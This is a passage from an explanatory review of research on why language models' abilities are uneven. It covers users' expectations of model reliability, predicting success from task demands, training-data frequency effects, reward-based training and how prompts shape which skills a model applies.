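In practice, users have to learn where a model fails by trying it on different tasks. Gans finds that this learning is slow, even for sophisticated users, when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. A user who stops using the AI for one kind of work also stops finding out whether it has improved at it.

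Gans doesn't fit his model to data, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. He assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common subjects, which training material also covers best, they will land in long gaps less often than he calculates. He also assumes that users know the average error, although they may only have benchmark scores from other kinds of task. Because expected error changes gradually along the line, the model describes weak areas better than it describes an answer that changes when someone rewords the question.

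### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge where a model will succeed. Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question may expect it to answer elementary math questions too, but conclude nothing about how well it knows Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues compare this to judging another person's expertise, though they did not test whether people judge models and people in the same way.

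These expectations affect how well a model performs in use, because people choose which questions to give it. Let h(x|f) be the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and let t(x,f) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy in use is then:

Σₓ h(x|f) × t(x,f)

A more capable model can score lower on this measure. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. But a user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. It will still give twice as many correct answers as the first model, so whether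 the user is worse off depends on how much harm the errors do.

To find out what people expect, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they didn't change it, so the researchers searched for pairs that were more likely to do so. People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

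Seeing a correct answer to one question sometimes made people more confident about another that the model got wrong. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after some football players swapped places. People who saw a correct answer to that question became more confident about a nearly identical question on Alice's position, which the model got wrong. People also became more confident about basic arithmetic after seeing a correct answer to an economics calculation, but the model failed at the arithmetic.

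Vafa and colleagues then compared the expectations with the actual answers of eight AI models, using a statistical model of the participants' beliefs rather than the participants themselves. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. When wrong answers were weighted so heavily that a user would need 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 compared with Alpaca's 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give users false confidence.

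The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and all eight models had low scores. Because errors were weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The results are therefore better evidence that people failed to anticipate errors in all these models than that they did so more for the larger ones.

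The survey is a limited guide to behaviour in 2026. Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, whereas regular users see hundreds, and people may have learned more about AI since 2024. The most advanced model included was GPT-4.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to replace intuition with ratings of what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, most of them covering abilities such as logical reasoning or kinds of knowledge such as natural science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

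Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of these its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

The researchers gave the questions to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on every scale, defined as the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 for natural science, so it should usually succeed at level 3 and usually fail well above level 5. Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can also suggest why the model will fail. A model with an ability of 2 in some skill will probably fail a question that demands level 4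 in that skill, even if its other abilities are high.

This helps explain why a label like "good at reasoning" is a poor guide for users. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version of the study later published in Nature, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning and knowledge.

The researchers trained a small statistical program for each model that used a question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model would answer correctly. They evaluated the program with AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average score as the estimate for every question.

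The program's average AUROC across the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks it had not seen in training, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It matched the ratings on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

An AUROC of 0.81 means the program puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. That accuracy could help a company decide which questions to send to which model, but it wouldn't be enough to approve a medical answer without checking it. The estimates were more accurate as overall rates, differing from the actual success rates on new tasks by about two percentage points on average.

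Microsoft describes the method as predicting performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, and the AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct, which can be high even for a useless forecast. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 84.3% of the time without ever warning of an error.

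Zhou and colleagues give users a rough version of the map that Gans's informed user has, but making one requires testing each new model on a large set of questions. Predictions for new benchmarks got worse mainly for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers think this is partly because the set had too few questions hard enough to make those models fail. All the questions were text, and most came from existing benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to long tasks with unclear goals.

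The consultants might have used the ratings to anticipate the problem with the brand task. One of the scales measures how hard it is to identify the relevant information, which in that case was in the interview notes. But the ratings describe what a question requires, so two wordings with the same demands get the same forecast, even if the model answers only one of them correctly.

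## Why does training produce uneven skills?

Two tasks can be equally hard for a person but appear at different rates in a model's training text. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding it means moving each letter back. Anyone who can decode shifts of one and three can also decode a shift of two. But GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and only 2% with a shift of two.

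### Frequency in the training text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, attribute this result to how common each shift is. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. Writers use a shift of 1 as the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and forum users hide text with 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences encoded with each of these shifts, and under 3% with each of the other 22.

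A language model computes probabilities even when a task has only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues therefore describe its problem in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

P(question | answer) measures how well an answer fits the question, and P(answer) measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If the model has only a weak grasp of the task, many answers seem to fit about equally well, so it gives the most common one. GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models performed this calculation, not that they do perform it.

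They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found that accuracy could depend on the frequency of the task, the answer and the input:

| What varied | Task | GPT-4, common version | GPT-4, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Converting English into Pig Latin, or into an invented equivalent | 39% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding text with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

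The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's training data and C4 is only a stand-in for it. One result also fits poorly, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

Training for reasoning reduced these effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. But when all the words to be sorted began with "i", which made the task harder, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most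 probable.

A reasoning model may also need more reasoning for a rare task, even when it gets the answer right. For example, o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more text to work out the second-letter ones.

Rare words can similarly make models worse at judging grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as the words become rarer. On one kind of passive sentence, six models' average accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. On causative sentences, yes/no accuracy fell from 93.1% to 83.9%. But accuracy barely changed when the researchers instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions, so the models had not simply lost the grammar.

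A model may also be able to find answers it seldom gives. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tests models on logic puzzles with several correct solutions. In one setting, models left to choose gave the solution that came last in a name-order search only 4–10% of the time. When the prompt included facts that identified a particular solution, they found it 95–100% of the time on average, wherever it came in the order. These results don't contradict McCoy and colleagues, because the study measures how often a solution appears in models' answers, not in their training text. They do show that a model seldom giving an answer is poor evidence that it lacks the skill to find it.

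### What reaches the model

Some information may be lost or obscured before text reaches the network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and gives the network a list of numbers for each one. A model that receives "strawberry" as one or two tokens doesn't get its ten letters separately, so it has to learn the spelling from other evidence, such as text that spells words out.

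Tokens are therefore a natural explanation for mistakes with letters, but McCoy and colleagues found limits to this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of 1,000 words that each formed a single token. The models had learned the spellings, so any trouble with letters had to come at least partly from using what they had learned. Tokens also can't easily explain the cipher results, since every shift turns ordinary words into strange strings.

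Even counting errors may come from how often numbers appear in text. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in text than 29.

Images pose a similar problem. Many models shrink a picture first, then divide it into small patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. This can lose fine details, such as the exact angle of a clock hand. But when a better prompt gets a model to read the same kind of image correctly, as with Claude and the eye charts, the model must have received enough detail. Lost detail is a more plausible cause when no prompt helps.

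### Skills that a machine can check

Karpathy's explanation concerns the later stages of training. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he argues that models improve fastest where training can use verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks, as in code and mathematics. Writing and consulting have no such checks. He contrasts a paid coding agent that can restructure a large program in an hour with ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbles easy questions. This comparison is weak evidence for his explanation, because he also says the voice mode uses an outdated model.

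In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. A checker rewarded correct final answers, while a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences, scored the whole response.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
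|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 76.6 |

The conversation score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins against a version of GPT-4, with another AI model as judge.

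Training on mathematics with automatically checked answers greatly improved conversation scores, but they remained well below those from chat training. The gap persisted even in a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, which scored 65.0 in conversation. This supports Karpathy's view that training with automatic checks improves some skills less than others.

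The chat results support it less well. The model trained on chat prompts had no reference answers, but it did about as well in mathematics and code as the model trained with a checker. So a skill can improve without its own automatic test, at least in a small model with short training. The conversation scores also depend on an AI judge's preferences, which may not match what an editor or a client would want.

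Other studies disagree about how far the benefits spread. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but hurt coding, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it improved coding by 24 points. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which used 92,000 checkable examples from six fields, suggests a possible pattern. Mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining, improved easily with training from other fields. Logic, simulation and work with tables, which are rarer, needed training in the same field. If this is right, gains from reinforcement learning spread mostly to skills that pretraining had already developed, and the unevenness of the pretraining text persists.

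Training on one task can also raise scores on another by teaching the model how to present its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated worked examples from another kind of mathematical task, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original score was low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the required form, so the ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of improved reasoning than the full 52-point gain. Yin and colleagues checked for this problem and found that formatting errors were rare throughout, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%.

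Training can leave gaps in a skill even when the result can be checked perfectly. DeepMind's Alpha programs mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, with a definite result at the end of every game. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* describes a class of games, some of them very simple, on which this method fails. One is Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. The program learns from the result whether it won, but not the general rule for winning.

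### What developers choose to train on

Developers decide which tasks to include in training, in what proportions, and whether the model should imitate solutions or find its own. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. One copy of Qwen3-14B-Base learned to reproduce a larger model's written solutions, and another received rewards for correct answers.

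Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the imitating copy's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the rewarded copy's stayed at 70.0%. Imitation also changed the model's output probabilities more, even on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces, which may explain why it disturbs other skills less.

The measure of transfer makes the rewarded copy's gains look broader than they were. It divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, the result was 29.3%, but it would be about 5% without one test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The evidence that imitation damaged other skills is stronger than the evidence that rewards improved them.

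Training can weaken even the skill that developers were trying to improve. When Yin and colleagues trained their small model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its MATH500 score fell from 71.6 to 65.8 and its score on doctoral-level science questions fell from 43.4 to 10.1.

Companies rarely publish their full training mixtures, so outsiders can't easily trace a commercial model's weakness to a particular choice. But The Yale Review describes a clear incentive to favour the skills that benchmarks test. High scores help researchers get papers accepted, and companies feature them when they release a model. A developer who trains on similar tasks will have better results to announce, even if the model doesn't improve elsewhere.

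### Shortcuts instead of a general procedure

A network may learn rules that work on its training examples without learning the procedure a person would use. The rulers in the skin-lesion photographs were a simple example. Longer problems give a network more chances to combine familiar fragments. Nouha Dziri, of the Allen Institute for AI, tested models on logic puzzles that require many linked deductions. She told Quanta Magazine that on hard tasks models may be unable to reason beyond their training data, or "they do an approximation, and that approximation can be wrong".

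A network can fail to learn a whole procedure even when it has the capacity to do so. Kishor Alo's *এআই কেন সাধারণ গুণ করতে ভুল করে*, a Bengali article, describes an experiment by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues on multiplying four-digit numbers. With standard training, models got under 1% right. They learned a partial solution that did not keep earlier results for later steps. When the researchers also trained a model to track the running sum, its accuracy rose to 99%. The same kind of network could learn the procedure with a better training signal, so the original failure came from what training had rewarded.

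### A model that solves only hard puzzles

Researchers seldom know everything a language model was trained on. Aatish Bhatia avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026) by training one from scratch on the 15-puzzle. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order.

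Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, the next ones list the tiles to move, and the full stop marks the end. He generated a million random boards, solved them with a conventional program, and trained a small GPT, the kind of network used in ChatGPT, to predict the next token.

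He then tested it on 3,000 new boards. It solved all but two, and in 2,996 cases it made the same moves as the program it had learned from. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and training covered about 0.00001% of them.

But the model failed on a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also started moving tiles on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

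The cause is how Bhatia chose the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a model trained on a million random boards had probably never started from an easy one. It also wouldn't have seen a full stop immediately after the opening 16 tokens, which is the right response to a solved board.

Rarity doesn't fully explain why the model fails when it starts from a nearly solved board. The hardest boards are rare too, yet Bhatia reports that the model can solve them, perhaps because they look as scrambled as the ordinary ones. Every training solution also passes through nearly solved boards just before it ends, and the model usually finishes those solutions correctly, working out the position from the starting board and a long list of moves. It seems to have learned to continue long solutions from scrambled boards rather than to choose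 a move from any position.

This clearly shows how training data can create a strange boundary, but Bhatia's model had seen only these solutions. General language models have read explanations of puzzles and examples of many other tasks, and their failures can look quite different. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four of them on the smaller 8-puzzle without letting them run code. Even when a separate program supplied only valid moves, none solved any of the puzzles. Illegal moves can't have been their only problem, because they also failed to plan a route to the solution.

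### Unevenness as a limited training budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to give one mathematical account of these causes. They treat training as a limited supply of pressure that different skills share unequally. Let θ be the model's weights and Cᵢ(θ) its ability at skill i. At each step t, training changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. If gₜ is the gradient of the error and ηₜ is the step size, the change in skill i is approximately:

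ΔCᵢ ≈ −ηₜ⟨∇Cᵢ, gₜ⟩

The angle brackets measure how closely the direction that improves the skill lines up with the gradient. If reducing the training error also happens to improve a skill, that skill grows. If the two directions are unrelated, it hardly changes. The skill's share of the pressure at that step is:

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, gₜ⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, gₜ⟩|

Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance across skills in total gain. Unlike the jaggedness index, this definition has no human baseline. A model that started far below people at one skill and far above them at another would count as smooth if both skills then improved equally.

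Their central theorem states that when some skills receive much more pressure than others during training, the gains must be uneven. It assumes that abilities change smoothly, that training never makes a relevant skill worse, and that the gain from a unit of pressure stays between fixed limits. The last assumption presupposes much of the conclusion, because it closely ties each skill's growth to its share of the pressure.

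The proof also has a gap. It establishes a minimum gain for each skill, but the actual gains could still be equal. Suppose training applies one unit of pressure to skill A and later two units to skill B, and an early unit produces twice as much improvement as a later one. A and B then gain the same amount, although B received twice the pressure. The theorem holds if a unit of pressure produces the same gain throughout training, but Shu and Wei don't assume this.

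Under a second theorem, when the budget is fixed, putting more pressure on one skill lowers the guaranteed gains in the others. Shu and Wei allow an exception when skills share parts, since practice at one then improves another. This exception may matter more than the rule. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of their mathematics prompts with chat prompts, the MATH500 score fell only from 78.8 to 78.6, while the conversation score rose from 65.8 to 76.6.

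Shu and Wei present no experiments, but they make predictions that others could test. One is that an uneven distribution of pressure early in training will forecast later unevenness better than model size does. Another is that adding a training objective for a neglected skill will revive it. The multiplication experiment fits this second prediction, although many simpler theories would predict the same result. Testing the theory properly also requires dividing ability into separate skills, and Shu and Wei accept that there is no single correct way to do that.

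### Is weak generalisation fundamental?

Researchers who agree on these causes can still disagree about whether more training will remove them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review that the unevenness comes from intrinsic limits of networks trained to mimic language. She contrasts people, who explore, act on the world and care about the consequences, with language models, which learn by passively predicting text. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem "very fundamental".

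Sutskever argued in 2023 that learning to predict text well requires a network to learn about the world and the people in it. The two statements are compatible, because a network could learn a great deal about the world and still need far more examples than a person does to apply that knowledge somewhere new.

The opposing view is that today's gaps reflect narrow training, and that a wide enough range of tasks will fill them. *REASONING GYM* (2025) provides some support. It trained a small model on one category of automatically generated problems and tested it on others. Training on algorithms improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games. But all the categories contained short problems with checkable answers, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks such as advising a client or editing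 a book.

Both sides of the dispute expect a model to improve at a task once developers train it on that task. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about several models from early 2025, states with certainty that training on the simple problems those models failed, including a sliding puzzle, would fix the failures. It objects that all their other training had not already done so. Models have since overcome many famous weaknesses, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because developers may have trained them on each one.

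The two views do make different predictions about tasks that models haven't been trained on. If weak generalisation is fundamental, models should keep making elementary mistakes on each new kind of task, and should need about as many examples to learn the tenth unfamiliar skill as the first. If wider training fills the gaps, newer models should fail less often on unfamiliar tasks and need fewer examples to learn them. The need for separate training in logic, simulation and tables fits Mitchell's view, while the gains in algebra from practising games fit the opposing one. To test this decisively, researchers would need to keep a varied set of tasks secret and count how many examples each generation of models needed to learn them. Outside researchers would struggle to do this with commercial models because they can't see the training data.

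## How does a prompt determine which skills a model uses?

Training gives a model its skills, and the prompt affects which of them it uses. A model learns from many kinds of text, such as recipes, software manuals and school worksheets, and the best next word often depends on which kind it is continuing. According to the main account of how prompts work, the model infers from its input what kind of text or task it has been given and answers accordingly. If it infers wrongly, it can give a wrong answer even when it has the skill to give the right one.

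### Inferring the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) put this account into mathematical form. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. One of their prompts lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to learn from such lists, but short biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that recognises this kind of text can predict what comes next.

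For a set of separate tasks, the formula is:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over every task the prompt might represent. Each term is the probability that the task would lead to this answer, multiplied by the probability that it is the right task given the prompt. Xie and colleagues call the tasks "concepts" and use an integral instead of a sum because concepts can vary continuously.

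Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

A task therefore has more influence on a model's output if it was common in training, or if the prompt looks like the text that usually goes with it. GPT-4 does better on common ciphers than on rare ones, which is consistent with the effect of training frequency.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the most probable answer becomes the one the intended task would give. If each example is half as probable under a rival task as under the intended one, ten examples reduce the rival's weight relative to the intended task by a factor of about a thousand. The examples must be informative enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, since real documents rarely jump from one person's nationality to another's name. The proof also assumes that the model learned the intended task in training,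 and that the separator between examples is not much more typical of one task than of another.

Because real training text is messy, the researchers tested the idea on a small artificial language in which a hidden concept shaped each document. Networks trained on it could pick up tasks from examples in the prompt, and they did better with more examples and longer ones. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. Larger networks also used the examples better, even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, a result that went beyond the theory.

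### Two readings of 9.11

Karpathy's question about 9.11 and 9.9 shows how the formula works. As a decimal, 9.9 is larger. As a software version, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the version reading a probability of 0.4 and the decimal reading 0.6, and that it slips and gives the opposite answer 5% of the time under either reading. The probability that it picks 9.11 is:

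0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41

If the prompt also includes the word "metres", and that word is 20 times as likely under the decimal reading, the odds in favour of decimals rise from 1.5:1 to 30:1. The model then picks 9.11 only about 8% of the time. The table extends this invented example to two other prompts.

| Prompt | Probability of the version reading | Answers that pick 9.11 |
|---|---|---|
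| The question alone | 40% | 41% |
| With "metres" | 3% | 8% |
| With "metres" and a second, independent cue of equal strength | 0.2% | 5% |
| With "software release", 20 times likelier under the version reading | 93% | 89% |

The model's skill at comparing numbers is the same in every row. The reading that causes most of the errors in the first row causes most of the correct answers in the last row, where 9.11 is correct. Better cues can't reduce the error rate below 5%, because the remaining errors are slips.

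Evidence from a real model suggests that competing associations contribute to this mistake. In 2024, the research lab Transluce used *Monitor*, its tool for inspecting language models, to examine Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, as it wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Some of the active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks and others with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model answered correctly more often. This is stronger evidence than the activity alone, because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

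*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that the same model's answer depended on the prompt's layout. The answer was always wrong when the question followed "Q:" and the answer followed "A:", and wrong 95% of the time in the model's chat format. In a simpler layout that ended with "Answer:", it was always right. Sandoval ran each layout 1,000 times but had turned off random word choice, so the repetitions add little evidence beyond a single run.

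He then copied part of one layer's internal activity from a successful run into a failing one. This corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the error. The model could therefore compare the two numbers correctly, but the layout affected whether it did.

Sandoval's other number pairs don't fit the version-number explanation well. A model that tended to read decimals as versions should also say 8.12 is larger than 8.7, but the tested model answered correctly in both the simple and the "Q:" layouts. It also compared 3.4 and 3.25 correctly. The error seems to come from something more specific to 9.11, which fits Transluce's finding about the September 11 attacks. Apart from 9.8 and 9.11, the only pair the model got wrong in the "Q:" layout was 10.9 and 10.11, and Sandoval's repair didn't work on that pair.

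*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization instead. The tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and the model then compares 11 with 9. If that were the whole explanation, the model should also wrongly judge 8.12 to be larger than 8.7. Tokenization may still contribute by making it easy to compare the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, which some prompts make the model more likely to do.

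### Task signals inside the model

If a model infers a task, some of its internal activity should represent that task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for this activity in the attention heads of models completing lists of examples, such as pairs of opposites. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one.

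The researchers first recorded each attention head's average output while a model read correct examples of a task. Then they gave the model examples that paired each word with a random partner, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects to get the task's function vector.

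The researchers then gave the model a single word, with no examples or instructions, and added the vector to its activity in a middle layer. Across six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or making a noun plural, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only words that the models handled correctly when given ten examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of an existing skill the vector brings out.

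The vector could override the text of the prompt. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 2.4% of the time, and adding the vector for opposites raised this to 52.7%. Adding a vector to a late layer had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers later computation rather than simply adding the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how several examples in a prompt combine in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, mainly using Google's small Gemma-2-2b. They extracted a vector for each example by preventing the model's last position from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt and reproduced most of that vector's effect on the model's answers.

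They also tested prompts containing ambiguous examples. A pair that maps a word to itself could illustrate copying or a letter-changing rule that leaves that word unchanged. The relevant heads gave more attention to unambiguous examples, and this preference grew when the examples could influence one another. This is similar to what Bayes' rule implies, since an example that is equally probable under two tasks doesn't help to choose between them. In ordinary prompts, though, the heads mostly favoured the latest examples, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify when the examples are independent and equally informative.

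A single task vector can't represent every task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector works like one example made by blending the examples in the prompt. They predicted that it would fail on high-rank mappings, roughly those with many independent parts, and confirmed this in practical language models. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that naturally formed vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question. A model may therefore have no internal record of the task that is separate from the input.

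A model also seems to represent the same task differently depending on how the user specifies it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared worked examples with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They identified the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-weight Llama models and only four in the 8-billion-weight ones. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is more than expected by chance, but most of the influential heads differ. Adding the vectors from both kinds of prompt usually worked better than adding either one. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding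 a larger vector rather than from extra information.

### How much does wording matter?

Early language models were very sensitive to their prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the order of worked examples caused large swings in accuracy in 2022, and that adding "let's think step by step" markedly improved reasoning in later work. In its own experiments, changing only the separator between examples could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points.

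Rewording the question had smaller effects on average. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) studied the range of answers a question can receive. They tested eight open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with about 20 rewordings of each. Some rewordings were more polite, and others moved the problem to an artist's studio or changed its layout. Another model checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

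| Model and test | Right on every wording | Right on the original | Right on at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, school mathematics | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4, school mathematics | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 14.2% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

The fall from 94.8% to 38.0% comes from requiring a right answer to every wording of a problem. A model that answers each wording correctly 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 20 wordings right on only 36% of problems. The fall is therefore compatible with rewording having almost no effect on average accuracy. But chance doesn't explain all the errors, because largely the same kinds of rewording lowered accuracy most across the models. Changes of persona, such as addressing the reader as an artist, were among the most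 damaging, although they don't change the problem's content.

The gains also need caution, because some may come from lucky guesses. Thakur and colleagues describe a change from wrong to right as revealing a capability that the original wording hid. But the general-knowledge test is multiple choice, and someone who guesses among four options 20 times will almost certainly be right at least once. The gains in school mathematics are better evidence of hidden skill, because a lucky guess is much less likely there.

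Some of the losses may also come from faulty rewordings. Several types of rewording remove content or add ambiguity, so the results depend on the checking model rejecting any version that changes the answer. Using other models to write, check and mark the questions reduced the average share of problems with a loss from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The researchers haven't compared the checks with human judgement.

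Reasoning models can be much steadier when only the instructions change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a step-by-step method, and a third told the model to reply with only a letter.

| Model | Simple question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
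|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
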